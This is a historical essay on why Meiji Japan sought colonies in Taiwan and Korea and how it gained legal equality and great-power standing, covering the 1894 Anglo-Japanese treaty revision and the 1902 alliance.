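In his best-known article on the expedition, published in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, Eskildsen calls it "mimetic imperialism". He argues that Japan took up Western imperialism along with Western civilization, before it had finished modernising. Westerners regarded the Japanese as at best half-civilized. By invading Taiwan in the name of civilization, the Japanese could treat others as less civilized and claim a higher status for themselves. Eskildsen therefore sees Japan's imitation of the Western empires as also a way of resisting them.

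Much of Eskildsen's evidence comes from newspapers and popular prints. Journalists exaggerated the villagers' savagery and reported that they ate their enemies. Illustrators contrasted the villagers with robust Japanese soldiers in Western dress. In April 1874 the *Tokyo Nichi Nichi shinbun* predicted that the expedition would "succeed in shaming the Westerners". Its correspondent in Taiwan, Kishida Ginkō, wrote that new territory and trade would make the nation's honour shine across the world, and his column raised the paper's sales by half.

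Nobody could claim to be civilizing the villagers, however, if they were mere savages who could not change. Japanese troops had captured an orphaned indigenous girl and tried to assimilate her, and Fraleigh's *Transplanting the Flower of Civilization* (2012) shows how newspapers, prints and photographs presented her as proof that her people could change. Tierney, a scholar of colonial literature, also finds "imperial mimicry" in the warships that Japan sent to Korea to obtain the unequal treaty of 1876, some two decades after Perry's warships had forced a treaty on Japan.

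This material shows that the reading public liked the idea of ranking with the West, but it is weaker evidence about the cabinet. Historians who start from the government's problems offer other motives. The military historian Edward Drea, quoted in the Taipei Times (2024), thinks that the expedition's main aim "was to deflect samurai energy and frustration". The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had lost their privileges under the new regime, and some were close to revolt. The army took men from the restless south of Kyushu and put them alongside loyal troops from the north of the island. A government with that problem needed a campaign somewhere, and the location may not have mattered much. Eskildsen also leaves room for this explanation in *Transforming Empire* (2019), where he ties the expedition to the new government's effort to consolidate its power at home.

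The security case appears most fully in a memorandum that LeGendre wrote for Soejima around the end of 1872. LeGendre warned that Western powers could colonise Korea to Japan's north and Taiwan to its south, and advised Japan to use the killings as a pretext for taking Taiwan first. He argued that holding Korea, Taiwan and the Pescadores would protect Japan from both Russian expansion and Chinese collapse. He expected no interference because Britain would rather see Japan in Taiwan than Russia there, and Russia would rather see Japan there than Britain. Soejima agreed with much of this, and had heard a rumour that Germany wanted the island. The memorandum alarmed the rest of the cabinet, which ordered Soejima to confine himself to the state's duty to its murdered people.

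Mizuno, in *Early Meiji Policies Towards the Ryukyus and the Taiwanese Aboriginal Territories* (2009), also emphasises security, together with prestige, but denies that Japan meant to encroach on Chinese territory. That is hard to reconcile with the seed and the settlers unless Japanese leaders believed the land was not China's, as some of them may have. Mavropoulos concludes that Japan sought parity with the West rather than strategic advantage, yet his summary of the article attributes Japan's push towards Taiwan to fears for the nation's safety. His documents support the summary at least as well as the conclusion.

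The best private evidence that Japan's leaders valued empire for status comes from Ōkubo. In February 1875 he gave the emperor a list of the Taiwan expedition's benefits, including foreign recognition that Japan could preserve law and order. He also mentioned safer seas, the position of Ryukyu and greater Japanese influence. But he was defending an expensive venture after the event, so the list may not show why he had backed it. What foreign praise there was does not clearly support the idea that colonies brought respect, because *The New York Times* welcomed Japan as "the youngest member of the family of civilized nations" in December 1874, when Japan had just agreed to give Taiwan back.

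### Leaving Asia, joining Europe

Historians who want to show that Japan sought an empire for international standing usually quote two texts from the 1880s that are about standing but not clearly about colonies.

On 16 March 1885 the newspaper *Jiji shinpō* published *Datsu-A Ron* ("On Leaving Asia"), an unsigned editorial that historians generally attribute to the paper's founder, Fukuzawa Yukichi. Three months earlier, Korean reformers whom Fukuzawa had supported had seized power in Seoul, and Chinese troops had crushed them within days. *Datsu-A Ron* compared Western civilization to measles, which nobody can keep out, but said that civilization does more good than harm. It argued that Japan had let this civilization in, while China and Korea had not and would probably lose their independence within a few years, when the civilized nations would divide up their lands.

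The writer was immediately worried about Japan's reputation. Westerners who saw arbitrary government in China or cruel punishments in Korea might assume that Japan was the same, just as people overlook a decent man who lives in a bad neighbourhood. He argued that Japan should therefore "cast our lot with civilized nations of the West" and treat its neighbours as Westerners did. In 1885 such treatment could have meant anything from unequal treaties to conquest. He did not specify which he meant, and he did not ask for a share of the lands that he expected others to divide.

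The editorial is much more famous now than it was then. Korhonen's *Leaving Asia?* (2013) describes a long quarrel among Japanese scholars over it. Hirayama Yō argued in 2004 that nobody can establish who wrote the piece, and that it drew no general attention in the nineteenth century. The historian Tōyama Shigeki brought it into scholarly debate in 1951, when Japanese intellectuals were looking for where their country had gone wrong. The political theorist Maruyama Masao pointed out that Fukuzawa used the phrase only once but wrote constantly about liberty, civilization and rights. Yasukawa Junosuke compiled a 72-page table of quotations to prove that Fukuzawa was a militarist who despised Asia, and he marked passages friendly to the Chinese as lies.

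A method that discards the contrary evidence cannot prove much, and Hirayama is more convincing about influence. Few people remembered the editorial, and it did not send Japan to war in 1894. It still shows what an educated journalist could think in 1885, and its author was not alone in the idea, since the same paper had printed a proposal by Hinohara Shōzō for a "Leave-Asia Society" in November 1884. *Fukuzawa Yukichi's Liberal Nationalism* describes Fukuzawa as an exceptionally popular writer with significant influence on public opinion, but this does not show that the editorial was influential, because he may not have written it.

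Inoue Kaoru's memorandum of 1887 is better evidence of official thinking because he wrote it for his colleagues as foreign minister. He described how quickly the Western powers were dividing the world into colonies and wrote that Japan had to respond with "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia". The University of Pittsburgh essay on Japanese expansion quotes this as an example of the belief that a first-rate country needed colonies.

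The sentence before it in Inoue's memorandum suggests a different meaning. Inoue wanted to make "our empire and people" resemble those of Europe, and by "empire" he meant Japan, which already called itself one. Critics attacked his plan for revising the treaties because it conceded too much to foreigners, and he was trying to save it by telling them that the country had to become European to survive. Read this way, the memorandum supports the view that ministers wanted equality with the West, but the method Inoue recommended was reform at home. Given what he said in 1872 about annexation, he may have wanted colonies as well, but this passage does not prove it.

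### Yamagata's line of interest

In March 1890, Prime Minister Yamagata Aritomo, the general who had built Japan's conscript army, circulated a memorandum on diplomatic policy to his ministers. He wrote that every state had to defend its "line of sovereignty", meaning its borders, and protect a "line of interest", an area outside those borders whose condition affected its safety. He had discussed the idea with Lorenz von Stein, a professor in Vienna who advised several Japanese statesmen. Yamagata identified Korea as the focus of Japan's line of interest.

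Russia was planning a railway across Siberia to the Pacific, which would let it move troops to East Asia much faster. Yamagata thought this would endanger Korea, and that a hostile power there would threaten Japan across a narrow strait. He proposed that Japan join China, Britain and Germany in guaranteeing Korea's neutrality, and that it build up its army and navy in the meantime. In December 1890 he used the same two lines to justify a larger military budget in a speech to the Diet, Japan's new parliament, though he did not name Korea.

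The two versions differ as one would expect from a man talking first to colleagues and then to the public, but the motive in both is the same and has little to do with national standing. In 1890 Yamagata did not ask for a colony and was prepared to accept a neutral Korea, which would have given Japan safety without the prestige of ruling it. But his doctrine had no natural limit. If Japan took Korea, Korea would become part of the line of sovereignty, and a new line of interest would run through Manchuria.

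### Which motive, and for which colony

Mark Peattie, a leading historian of the Japanese empire, thought strategy mattered most. "No colonial empire of modern times was as clearly shaped by strategic considerations," he wrote in a passage quoted in the University of Pittsburgh essay. Traders, missionaries and adventurers had often acquired territory that European states had not planned to take. Japan's central government decided each time to use force to gain land that would serve the country's immediate strategic interests. Peattie allowed that Taiwan might be the one exception.

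The texts support his view on Korea. LeGendre in 1872 and Yamagata in 1890 were both writing for policymakers, and both feared that Russia or another power would occupy the peninsula. A Prussian adviser's description of Korea as a dagger thrust at the heart of Japan was widely repeated. The fear was reasonable, even if the remedy was not, because Russia did become Japan's rival in Korea after 1895. This makes it harder to dismiss the talk of defence as a cover for ambition.

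The motive for taking Taiwan is less clear. The government's conduct of the armistice talks shows that it chose to take the island in 1895, so if Taiwan is an exception, it must be because the island mattered less to Japan's safety. That would make status a more plausible motive. But the writings that connect Taiwan most directly with prestige date from 1874, when the first attempt failed, and even then fears about other powers and worries about the samurai were also possible motives. It would take papers from the winter of 1894–95 to show that prestige decided the matter the second time.

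The economic texts concern China more than either colony. In 1895 the diplomat Komura Jutarō urged his government to use its victory to expand its commercial privileges, because China could become a great market for Japanese fish and manufactures. Such privileges did not require colonies, and Japan obtained them by treaty at Shimonoseki. The historian Peter Duus found that big business largely supported expansion until 1905. He describes business leaders and ministers as thinking along parallel tracks, which is a weaker claim than that businessmen drove the policy.

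Many Japanese thought that status produced security, so the two are harder to separate than these examples suggest. According to *Breaking Company*, an essay on Meiji Japan and its neighbours, Fukuzawa and his contemporaries believed that Japan's territorial and economic security depended on having a government and army that the West respected. On that view, Europeans were less likely to colonise a country they respected, and a minister who spoke of prestige might have been thinking of survival. Yamagata's willingness to settle for a neutral Korea helps to distinguish the two motives, because it is one of the few cases in which a prime minister recommended a policy that would have brought safety without prestige.

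### The case against empire

Japanese critics of empire were a minority, and several changed their minds. They are worth reading partly because they took the arguments for empire based on status, security and trade seriously and answered them.

Nakae Chōmin, a liberal journalist who had translated Rousseau, doubted that European conduct was worth imitating. In an 1882 essay, he recalled stopping at Port Said and Saigon on his way home from France and seeing Europeans treat the local people worse than dogs or pigs. He thought that people who were proud of their civilization and despised others for lacking it were not civilized.

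In 1887, the year of Inoue's memorandum, Nakae published *A Discourse by Three Drunkards on Government*, in which three men argue over brandy and beer. One, the Champion of the East, says that Japan is too small to survive unless it seizes half or a third of a large, rich and weak country, which he doesn't name but is plainly China. He adds that war would rid Japan of men who pine for the old days, whom he compares to a tumour that the country must cut out. Drea finds a very similar motive in 1874. The Champion's opponent, the Gentleman of Western Learning, says that Japan can never match European armaments and should disarm, become a democracy and rely on moral example. Their host thinks that both men exaggerate the danger. He says that nations go to war more often out of fear and rumour than real hostility, and that Japan should keep a defensive army and make a friend of China. Nakae ends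 the argument there, but in 1900 he joined a league that wanted a harder line against Russia.

The Christian writer Uchimura Kanzō at first supported the war with China. In 1894 he published a justification of it in English, telling foreign readers that Japan was fighting for Korean independence. By May 1895 he was ashamed of it, and told an American friend that the righteous war had become a "piratic" one. In June 1903, when much of the press was demanding war with Russia, he came out against all war in the newspaper *Yorozu chōhō*. He argued in part from the results of the war with China. Japan had spent 200 million yen and lost 10,000 lives, and had gained a little honour and the rank of marquis for Itō Hirobumi, prime minister during the war. Korea's independence, the supposed purpose, was weaker than before, the partition of China had begun, and Japanese taxpayers were worse off. Uchimura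 did not deny that victory had brought Japan some standing, but he thought it too little for what Japan had lost. He left the paper that October when it began to support war.

Okakura Kakuzō, an art historian who worked at the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston, made the most quoted remark on the subject in *The Book of Tea* (1906), which he wrote in English. He said that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and had called it civilized "since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields". If he was right, Japan's army was what impressed the West. He did not mention Taiwan, which Japan had by then ruled for eleven years. But the remark is one observer's sardonic aside, and Okakura did not consistently oppose expansion. Two years earlier, in *The Awakening of Japan*, he had defended the war with Russia to American readers and repeated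 the image of Korea as a dagger pointed at Japan.

Ishibashi Tanzan, an economic journalist who became prime minister in 1956, made the most thorough attack on the empire in the weekly *Tōyō keizai shinpō*. In the summer of 1921 the United States invited Japan to a conference in Washington on naval arms and the Pacific. In a series of editorials, Ishibashi urged the government to go there ready to give up everything: Korea, Taiwan, its position in Manchuria and its claims in China.

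He began with trade. In 1920 Japan's imports and exports with Korea, Taiwan and the Kwantung territory, the tip of the Liaodong peninsula that Japan had taken over from Russia, came to a little over 900 million yen. Trade with the United States was 1,438 million, with India 587 million and with Britain 330 million. Each of the three possessions traded less with Japan than Britain did. He added that they did not supply enough iron, coal, oil or cotton for Japanese industry to depend on them. These figures are better evidence that Japan could live without colonies than that the colonies were useless, since 900 million yen was about as much as Japan's trade with India and Britain combined.

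Ishibashi also rejected soldiers' claim that Japan needed Korea and Manchuria as a shield. He argued that no power had any reason to attack the Japanese home islands, and that if war came it would be over the territories. In his view, Japan needed a large army and navy because it held those places or was thinking of taking more. Without the territories, it could spend the money on education and industry.

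Ishibashi also argued that giving up the colonies would raise Japan's standing. Koreans and Taiwanese would sooner or later demand self-government, he wrote, and Japan would do better to grant it before being forced to. If Japan did so at the Washington Conference, Britain and the United States would have to justify their own possessions to a country that had renounced its empire, and China and other weak nations would look to Japan as a leader. Like the ministers of the 1880s, Ishibashi wanted other nations to think highly of Japan, but he had these weaker nations in mind. The government ignored his proposal, and Japan kept Korea and Taiwan until 1945.

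## The dates and terms on which Japan gained legal equality

Legal equality is the easier part of great-power status to check, because foreign governments granted it in dated treaties. Britain's treaty mattered most. James Hoare notes in Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues' *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (1999) that the British were the biggest traders in Japan's ports and that only Britain had made full provision for consular courts. On 16 July 1894, nine months before Japan acquired Taiwan, British foreign secretary Lord Kimberley and Japanese negotiator Aoki Shūzō signed a treaty in London that would close those courts.

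### What the treaty gave each side

Under Article XX of the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (text in "The World and Japan" Database), the jurisdiction of British courts in Japan would "absolutely and without notice cease" on the day the treaty came into force, and Japanese courts would take over. Article XVIII merged the foreign settlements, the port districts where foreigners lived, into the surrounding Japanese municipalities. In return, Articles I and III let British subjects travel, live and trade anywhere in Japan. They could own houses and shops but could only lease land.

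Japanese subjects gained the same rights in Britain, though not throughout its empire. Article XIX left out India, Canada, New Zealand, all six Australian colonies and several others unless each chose to join within two years. Several Australian colonies and British Columbia objected because they wanted to keep Japanese immigrants out.

Japan did not recover full control of its tariff under the new treaty. Earlier treaties had held import duties at 5 per cent since 1866. A protocol to the new treaty replaced this rate with a schedule running from 5 per cent on rails and pig iron to 8 per cent on cotton yarn, 10 per cent on cotton cloth and 15 per cent on sole leather. Japan could set its own duties on other goods, subject to the most-favoured-nation clause, but the schedule covered the textiles and metals that Britain most wanted to sell. Sir Edward Grey, a junior Foreign Office minister,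 told the House of Commons in August 1894 that Japan could not in practice charge British subjects the new duties until other countries had accepted them too (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 August 1894 vol 28 c1239*).

Under Article XXI, the treaty could not take effect until five years after signature, and then only if Japan had given a year's notice. It would run for twelve years, and after eleven either side could give notice to end it. The treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, and UK Parliament dates Japan's notice of termination to 17 July 1910, exactly eleven years later.

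Japan gained tariff autonomy in July 1911, less than a year after it annexed Korea in August 1910, but the annexation did not set the timing. Japan had given notice to end the old tariff limits some weeks before the annexation, on a date that it and Britain had fixed in 1894. The preface to the collection by Cortazzi and colleagues connects the final negotiation with Japan's confidence after beating Russia. That confidence may have affected what Japan asked for in the new commercial treaty of 1911, in which it still made some concessions to Britain, but it did not affect when the old limits could end.

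### Why Britain gave way

Japan had been asking for treaty revision since 1872, but for years the most-favoured-nation clause hindered it. In 1873 Italy seemed willing to give up some of its legal protection in exchange for access to the inland silk districts, but it withdrew when the other powers objected. The United States was sympathetic in 1878, but the other powers said they would claim anything the Americans gained without themselves submitting to Japanese courts. British residents also argued that concessions in Japan would endanger Britain's much larger interests in China.

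Yu Suzuki's *Relationship with Distance* (2015), a study of British and Japanese policy before the war with China, describes how the talks then failed on the Japanese side. In 1887 Inoue Kaoru offered three safeguards in return for the end of consular courts. Western judges would hear criminal cases involving Westerners, foreigners would have separate prisons and be exempt from the death penalty, and Japan would show the powers its complete draft codes before the treaty took effect. Gustave Boissonade, the government's French legal adviser, objected that such a compromise contradicted the spirit of constitutional government. The agriculture minister, Tani Tateki, and the press also protested, and Inoue gave up the talks and resigned. Ōkuma Shigenobu tried again on much the same terms, and in October 1889 a political activist attacked and badly wounded him.

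Aoki, the next foreign minister, withdrew all three safeguards. The Japanese now argued that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament could not accept foreign judges. Reform had strengthened Japan's case, but it had also made its terms stricter, because opponents could now attack any compromise in the new parliament.

British diplomats in Japan and senior Foreign Office officials already favoured giving up Britain's courts there. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, overruled them because he did not believe that Japanese justice could reach a Western standard. He still held that view when he gave way in October 1889. He did so because he had learned that the United States and Germany were ready to abandon their own courts, and he thought that holding out would damage Britain's relations with Japan.

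Salisbury's reasoning weakens the legal reform explanation, because he made the decision even though he thought Japan had failed the test. Japan also had not finished its reforms. In the early 1890s the Diet rejected the government's final proposal for the legal codes, which members thought neglected Japanese tradition. Britain still signed in 1894, but with the five-year delay and a separate note from the Japanese minister in London about the operation of the codes. Japan also promised to join the international conventions on patents and copyright before the British courts closed. British officials evidently still cared about Japanese law, but they were willing to sign before the reforms were complete.

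British officials also worried that Japan might cancel the old treaty. When Ōkuma suggested in 1889 that Japan threaten to do this, most of his colleagues dismissed the idea because it might give Britain grounds for war. Yu Suzuki shows that senior British officials didn't like the prospect of war either. To hold Japan to the treaty, they might have to fight a country that was much harder to defeat than in the 1860s, and then justify the cost to Parliament.

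Japan reopened negotiations in July 1893. Anti-foreign feeling was strong that autumn, when the British court in Shanghai ruled against Japan over a collision between the warship *Chishima* and a British steamer, and a mob attacked the British legation's chaplain. Many politicians preferred the old treaties to any new one that would let foreigners into the interior. The government dissolved the lower house at the end of December, when the house took up a bill criticising the negotiations. Maurice de Bunsen, who was running the British legation in Tokyo, advised London in January 1894 to deal with this "strong and friendly" government while it was still in power.

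The next day Francis Bertie, an assistant under-secretary at the Foreign Office, wrote the memorandum that comes closest to explaining Britain's decision. He warned that if Britain refused to negotiate, party politics could drive any Japanese government to denounce the treaty, leaving Britain with no trade advantages and no means on the spot to enforce its rights. Japan's navy was nearly as strong as China's, its coast defences were almost finished, and it had 70,000 well-armed and well-drilled troops. Bertie added that Japan, China and Britain all wanted to keep Russia out of Korea. Rosebery, then foreign secretary, agreed.

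In the passage that Yu Suzuki quotes, Bertie was counting ships and troops, as the military explanation predicts, and did not discuss Japanese judges. The order of events fits the legal-reform explanation well, but these papers give more weight to force and trade. Legal reform probably explains why many British officials found abolition acceptable by the late 1880s, and the fear of denunciation explains why they settled the matter in 1894. Nigel Brailey, another contributor to the collection by Cortazzi and colleagues, goes further, suggesting that the powers were less concerned with making concessions than with keeping Japan inside the "comity of nations".

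Japan's ambitions abroad counted against it. Between 1880 and 1894 successive British ministers in Tokyo worried that public pressure would push the Japanese government into an expedition to Korea, as they believed it had in Taiwan in 1874. In January 1890 Hugh Fraser, the minister at the time, called the Japanese "eminently shortsighted, fierce, vain-glorious, and excitable" and complained of newspapers calling for reckless adventures overseas. His remarks suggest that Japanese activity in Korea and Taiwan had not convinced the British that Japan was civilized.

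### The treaty and the war with China

The treaty with Britain was well advanced before Japanese troops landed in Korea, which weakens the argument that empire brought equality because Japan was already behaving like an imperial power when Britain signed. JACAR's *Outbreak of the war* records that a brigade of 8,000 Japanese troops began landing at Incheon, the port for Seoul, on 12 June 1894. The foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, had written on 17 May that Aoki had reported major progress in London, and the prime minister did not authorise the army to mobilise a brigade until 22 May.

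Japan's troops in Korea nearly kept Britain from signing the treaty. Aoki went to the Foreign Office on 14 July to sign it, but officials told him they could not go ahead. The British representative in Seoul had reported that Ōtori Keisuke, Japan's minister there, had asked the Korean government to dismiss its British naval adviser. Mutsu replied that Ōtori denied it, and Britain signed two days later.

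The British government treated Korea and the treaty as separate questions, but the Japanese government did not. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's file of correspondence by Ōtori and Mutsu, *From 2 July, 1894 to 23 July, 1894*, includes an English-language telegram telling Ōtori to befriend the British consul despite his "very strange and blamable" conduct. The reasons given were that England had been friendly over treaty revision and that Japan's object was to contend with China and Korea while staying on good terms with everyone else. Japanese ministers evidently thought that their policy in Korea might lose them British goodwill, and did not expect it to gain them any.

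When Britain signed the treaty, Japan was not widely expected to defeat China. A British naval and military intelligence report dated the same day rated Japan's navy above China's northern fleet, but Vice-Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle, who commanded the British squadron in those waters, expected China to win, as did many Western observers in the region. On 30 July Rosebery, by now prime minister, argued against using force to stop the war because it would alienate Japan, which he called "a Power of great magnitude in those seas" and a barrier to Russia. Fighting had begun only five days earlier, so his opinion of Japan's strength owed little to victory and nothing to Taiwan, though the crisis may have given him another reason to want Japan's friendship.

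The ratification dates only weakly support the argument that conquest won Japan legal equality. Britain ratified the treaty with Japan on 17 July, the day after signing and before any fighting. Japan ratified it on 24 August, during the war, and the two governments exchanged ratifications in Tokyo the next day.

These dates help explain why people credited the treaty to Japan's victories. Grey told the Commons that the government would publish the treaty only after ratifications were exchanged, so the public could not read it until the war was under way. An undated American editorial, preserved as Utah Digital Newspapers' *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, describes the revision as following the news of Japan's victories over China, which was the order in which readers heard of them. It predicts that the United States and other countries will follow Britain's example, but does not claim that the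 victories produced the treaty.

Japan's military victories better explain the treaties that other countries signed later. The United States concluded its treaty on 22 November 1894 (*Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan*, published by govinfo), when Japan was winning on land and at sea. But five years earlier Salisbury had believed that the Americans were ready to give up their courts in Japan, so the war could at most have hurried them.

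Japan still had to go through the usual bargaining over commercial treaties after its military victory and acquisition of Taiwan. France and Germany were holding out in August 1895, four months after the acquisition. Itō Hirobumi told the new British minister, Ernest Satow, that France wanted lower duties on its products and that both countries wanted their subjects to be able to own land. In March 1896 Satow heard from a former journalist that Germany would not sign until Japan ordered a battleship and a cruiser from German yards. This account was second-hand, and the informant had himself become a dealer in concessions, but it fits what Itō said.

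### Consular courts in Korea and China

By then Japan had long run its own consular courts abroad. It failed to get an unequal treaty from China in 1872, but Article X of its 1876 treaty with Korea let Japanese officials try Japanese subjects accused of crimes in the open ports. The treaty gave Korea no such right in Japan.

Japan used its treaty rights in Korea much as the Western powers used theirs in Japan. When Korean provincial governors banned rice exports, Japanese merchants lost money and their government asked for 140,000 yen in compensation. Because the Korean government was nearly bankrupt, the Japanese minister in Seoul, Kajiyama Teisuke, recommended accepting the 48,000 to 60,000 yen it said it could afford. Tokyo refused, replaced him with an inexperienced politician and sent an ultimatum in May 1893. Korea agreed to pay about 110,000 yen. Two months later Japan submitted its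 draft of an equal treaty to Britain.

Japan did not gain legal equality soon after imposing an unequal treaty on Korea, even if the treaty was meant to prove that Japan belonged with the great powers. When Japan had had consular courts in Korea for thirteen years, Salisbury was still insisting that Japanese judges were not good enough for British subjects. The British courts in Japan did not close for another ten years.

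An 1871 treaty let Chinese consuls in Japan and Japanese consuls in China try their own countries' subjects. The war ended that arrangement, and the peace treaty promised Japan a new commercial treaty modelled on China's treaties with European powers. The new treaty, concluded in July 1896, kept Japan's consular courts in China but put Chinese subjects in Japan under Japanese courts.

In Chinese ports, Japan gained equality with the Europeans by sharing their privileges over the Chinese, so this equality depended on China's subordination. But Japan won the privileges by defeating China in war, and did not need to govern any Chinese territory to use them. The privileges also did nothing to end the foreign courts in Japan, which Britain had already agreed to close.

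### Ambassadors and lists of great powers

Great-power rank is harder to date than legal equality because no treaty conferred it. One formal sign was the exchange of ambassadors. In the nineteenth century, the great powers sent ambassadors to one another but sent most other states ministers, who ranked lower and headed legations instead of embassies. Britain raised its legation in Tokyo to an embassy in December 1905, and the other great powers did the same over the next few years.

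Britain sent Japan an ambassador about three months after Japan made peace with Russia and a few weeks after Japan made Korea a protectorate. No great power had sent one before, although Japan had defeated China and had ruled Taiwan for ten years. Nobody could yet have been impressed by how well Japan governed Korea, so the demonstration explanation is unlikely here. The military explanation fits better. The exchange explanation remains possible, because Japan needed the other powers to accept the protectorate. An embassy was not conclusive proof of rank, since the Ottoman Empire had received ambassadors for centuries while foreign consuls tried their own countries' subjects in its cities.

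Political scientists also have to decide when Japan became a great power, because many studies of war compare great powers with other states. The Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and states, keeps a separate list of major powers, according to its *State System Membership Codebook V2024* (2024). The list includes Japan from April 1895, the month of the peace treaty with China. Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983) counts Japan from 1905. The ten-year gap reflects disagreement about whether defeating China was enough or Japan also had to defeat a European power.

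Both dates mark the end of a war that Japan won, which suggests that the compilers were thinking of victories. They cannot have required overseas colonies, since both lists include Austria-Hungary, which had none. But the lists are poor evidence of what governments thought at the time, because they reflect the later judgement of scholars who already knew the usual story of Japan's rise. The set of states eligible for such lists can also be biased. Fazal reports in *State Membership in the International System* that the project's basic list of states has been criticised as Eurocentric, because before 1920 it includes only states where Britain and France had established diplomatic missions.

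The wars that ended in 1895 and 1905 each brought Japan both victory and territory, so their effects can be separated only by a year in which Japan gained or lost one without the other. In November 1895 Japan gave up Liaodong, though it had still beaten China, and it kept its place on the Correlates of War list. The annexation of Korea in 1910 comes closest to gaining a colony without a victory, and Japan's formal rank did not rise afterwards. But Japan already had embassies by then, which left little rank to gain, and it had controlled Korea for five years, so the annexation added little new territory.

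## What British and Japanese records show about the 1902 alliance

Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Hayashi Tadasu, Japan's minister in London, signed the alliance on 30 January 1902, nearly four years before Britain sent Japan an ambassador at the end of 1905. British ministers had argued over the alliance in writing for months, and many of their letters and cabinet papers survive. Any minister who valued Japan more because it governed Taiwan had ample opportunity to write that down.

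### What the two governments promised

*Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (UK Treaty Series, 1902) has six short articles, with the military promises in Articles II and III. If either ally went to war with one power to defend its interests in China or Korea, the other would stay neutral and try to keep other powers from joining the enemy. If another power joined the enemy, the neutral ally had to enter the war, and the two allies would make peace together.

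Russia was the likely enemy, and France was its ally. If Japan fought Russia over Korea, Britain would stay out unless France joined Russia, in which case Britain would fight both. This gave France good reason to leave Russia to fight alone. Japan had the same obligation to Britain if Britain fought Russia over China and France joined in, but not if the war began over India or in the Mediterranean, the places that worried many British ministers most.

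Under Article IV, neither government could make a separate arrangement with another power that harmed these interests without first consulting its ally. Article V required them to communicate "fully and frankly" when the interests were in danger. The alliance would last five years and then continue until one side ended it with a year's notice, but it could not lapse while either ally was at war.

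In Article I, both governments recognised the independence of China and Korea and declared that they had no "aggressive tendencies" in either country. The next sentence fits awkwardly with this, since it describes Japan as "interested in a peculiar degree politically as well as commercially and industrially" in Korea. Either ally could take whatever measures were indispensable to protect its interests if another power threatened them, or if disturbances in China or Korea endangered its subjects.

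A commercial interest in Korea was compatible with Korean independence, but it is harder to see how Korea could remain independent if Japan had a political interest there and could send troops whenever there was disorder. The troops that Japan sent during the Korean rebellion of 1894 had ended up fighting China for control of the country, so there was reason to doubt that future interventions would be temporary. Korea was not a party to the treaty, but the article gave British approval to something close to the "line of interest" that Yamagata had drawn through Korea in 1890.

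The 1902 treaty does not mention Taiwan. Its promises of help covered only the interests described in Article I, so it is unclear whether Japan could have called on Britain if two powers had attacked Taiwan but not China or Korea.

### A colony but no battleships

In October 1895, six months after China ceded Taiwan, Lord Salisbury wrote to Ernest Satow, the British minister in Tokyo, that Britain's "strategic or military interest in Japan can easily be overestimated". Sugawara (2014) quotes the letter in *A Matter of Imperial Defence*, a study of Arthur Balfour's part in the alliance. Salisbury did not believe that Japan could stop Russia, and thought it more likely to join Russia in dividing up China. In 1889 he had doubted that Japanese judges could reach a Western standard, and had called Japan "the mushroom civilization", meaning that it had grown too fast to last.

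Balfour, who was Salisbury's nephew and led the House of Commons for him, took even less interest. In 1893 he had scolded his friend George Curzon for wasting his travels in Asia on "effete civilisation". But Curzon wrote in an 1894 book, before he knew how the war with China would end, that Japan could become "the Britain of the Far East". Neither man's opinion had anything to do with Taiwan, since Curzon admired Japan before it had the island, and Salisbury and Balfour were unimpressed afterwards.

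Salisbury had a fair military case in 1895. John Chapman, in his half of Nish and Chapman's *On the Periphery of the Russo-Japanese War Part I* (2004), points out that Japan fought China without a single warship above 5,000 tons. British yards had not yet delivered its first battleships, and without them it could not have defended itself against the Russian, French or even German fleet. By the middle of 1902 Japan had seven battleships. It had paid for much of its naval expansion with China's indemnity, so victory over a neighbour did help to make it a desirable ally. But Japan held Taiwan in both 1895 and 1902, and the British government wanted an alliance only in 1902.

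In China, meanwhile, Germany seized the port of Kiaochow in November 1897, and Russia moved into Port Arthur. British ministers looked for a harbour of their own and settled on Weihaiwei, which Japanese troops were occupying until China finished paying the indemnity. Curzon, by now a junior minister at the Foreign Office, and Francis Bertie, the official who had argued for the treaty of 1894, thought taking the port would bring Japan closer to Britain.

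In a note of March 1898, Balfour, who was running the Foreign Office while Salisbury was ill, asked whether Britain could resist Russia, Germany and France together in East Asia "(a) without Japan (b) with Japan". He also wanted to know whether Tokyo would support the British lease. Itō Hirobumi, who was prime minister again, and his foreign minister replied only that they would not object if the port went to a power willing to help China stay independent. Balfour suspected that Japan and Russia had already struck a bargain. No one has shown that they made one over Port Arthur, but in April they signed an agreement about Korea.

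The British takeover of Weihaiwei in May comes close to fitting the exchange explanation. Japan was holding Chinese territory that Britain wanted, Britain asked for its approval, and Japanese officers there helped with the handover. But everyone expected the Japanese to leave once China had paid its indemnity, so their consent, though convenient for Britain, was hardly a reason to form an alliance.

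That August, Balfour wrote that no power could deny Russia an overland route to Peking "except, perhaps, Japan and us in combination", but he then sought an agreement with Russia instead. Sugawara attributes this choice to what each country could offer Britain: Russia could promise to leave the Yangtze valley to British business if Britain left Manchuria to Russia, while Japan had no sphere of influence in China and so nothing comparable to offer. This is Sugawara's reasoning, not Balfour's own statement. If it is right, possessions and claims did matter in British diplomacy, and three years of ruling Taiwan had not given Japan any that mattered to Britain.

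### Peking and Manchuria

In June 1900 the Boxers, a Chinese anti-foreign movement, besieged the foreign legations in Peking. An international force relieved the legations in August, and Japan, the nearest of the powers, supplied the largest contingent. *Our Brothers Across the Ocean* (Adams, 2002) quotes a British official at Tientsin, the port for Peking, who told Lansdowne that the British, American and Japanese detachments "have worked as if they had been one army".

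The Admiralty was watching as well. It had recently posted an attaché, Captain C. L. Ottley, to cover America and Asia, and he spent more than a year in Tokyo. Japanese officers were extremely secretive and he could not speak the language, but he insisted on seeing ships and installations for himself. Chapman writes that the director of naval intelligence concluded from Ottley's reports that the Japanese fleet was virtually mobilised during the rising. At the end of the year the British ministers in Peking and Tokyo exchanged posts, so Sir Claude MacDonald, who had been inside the besieged legations, was Britain's representative in Japan when the alliance talks began.

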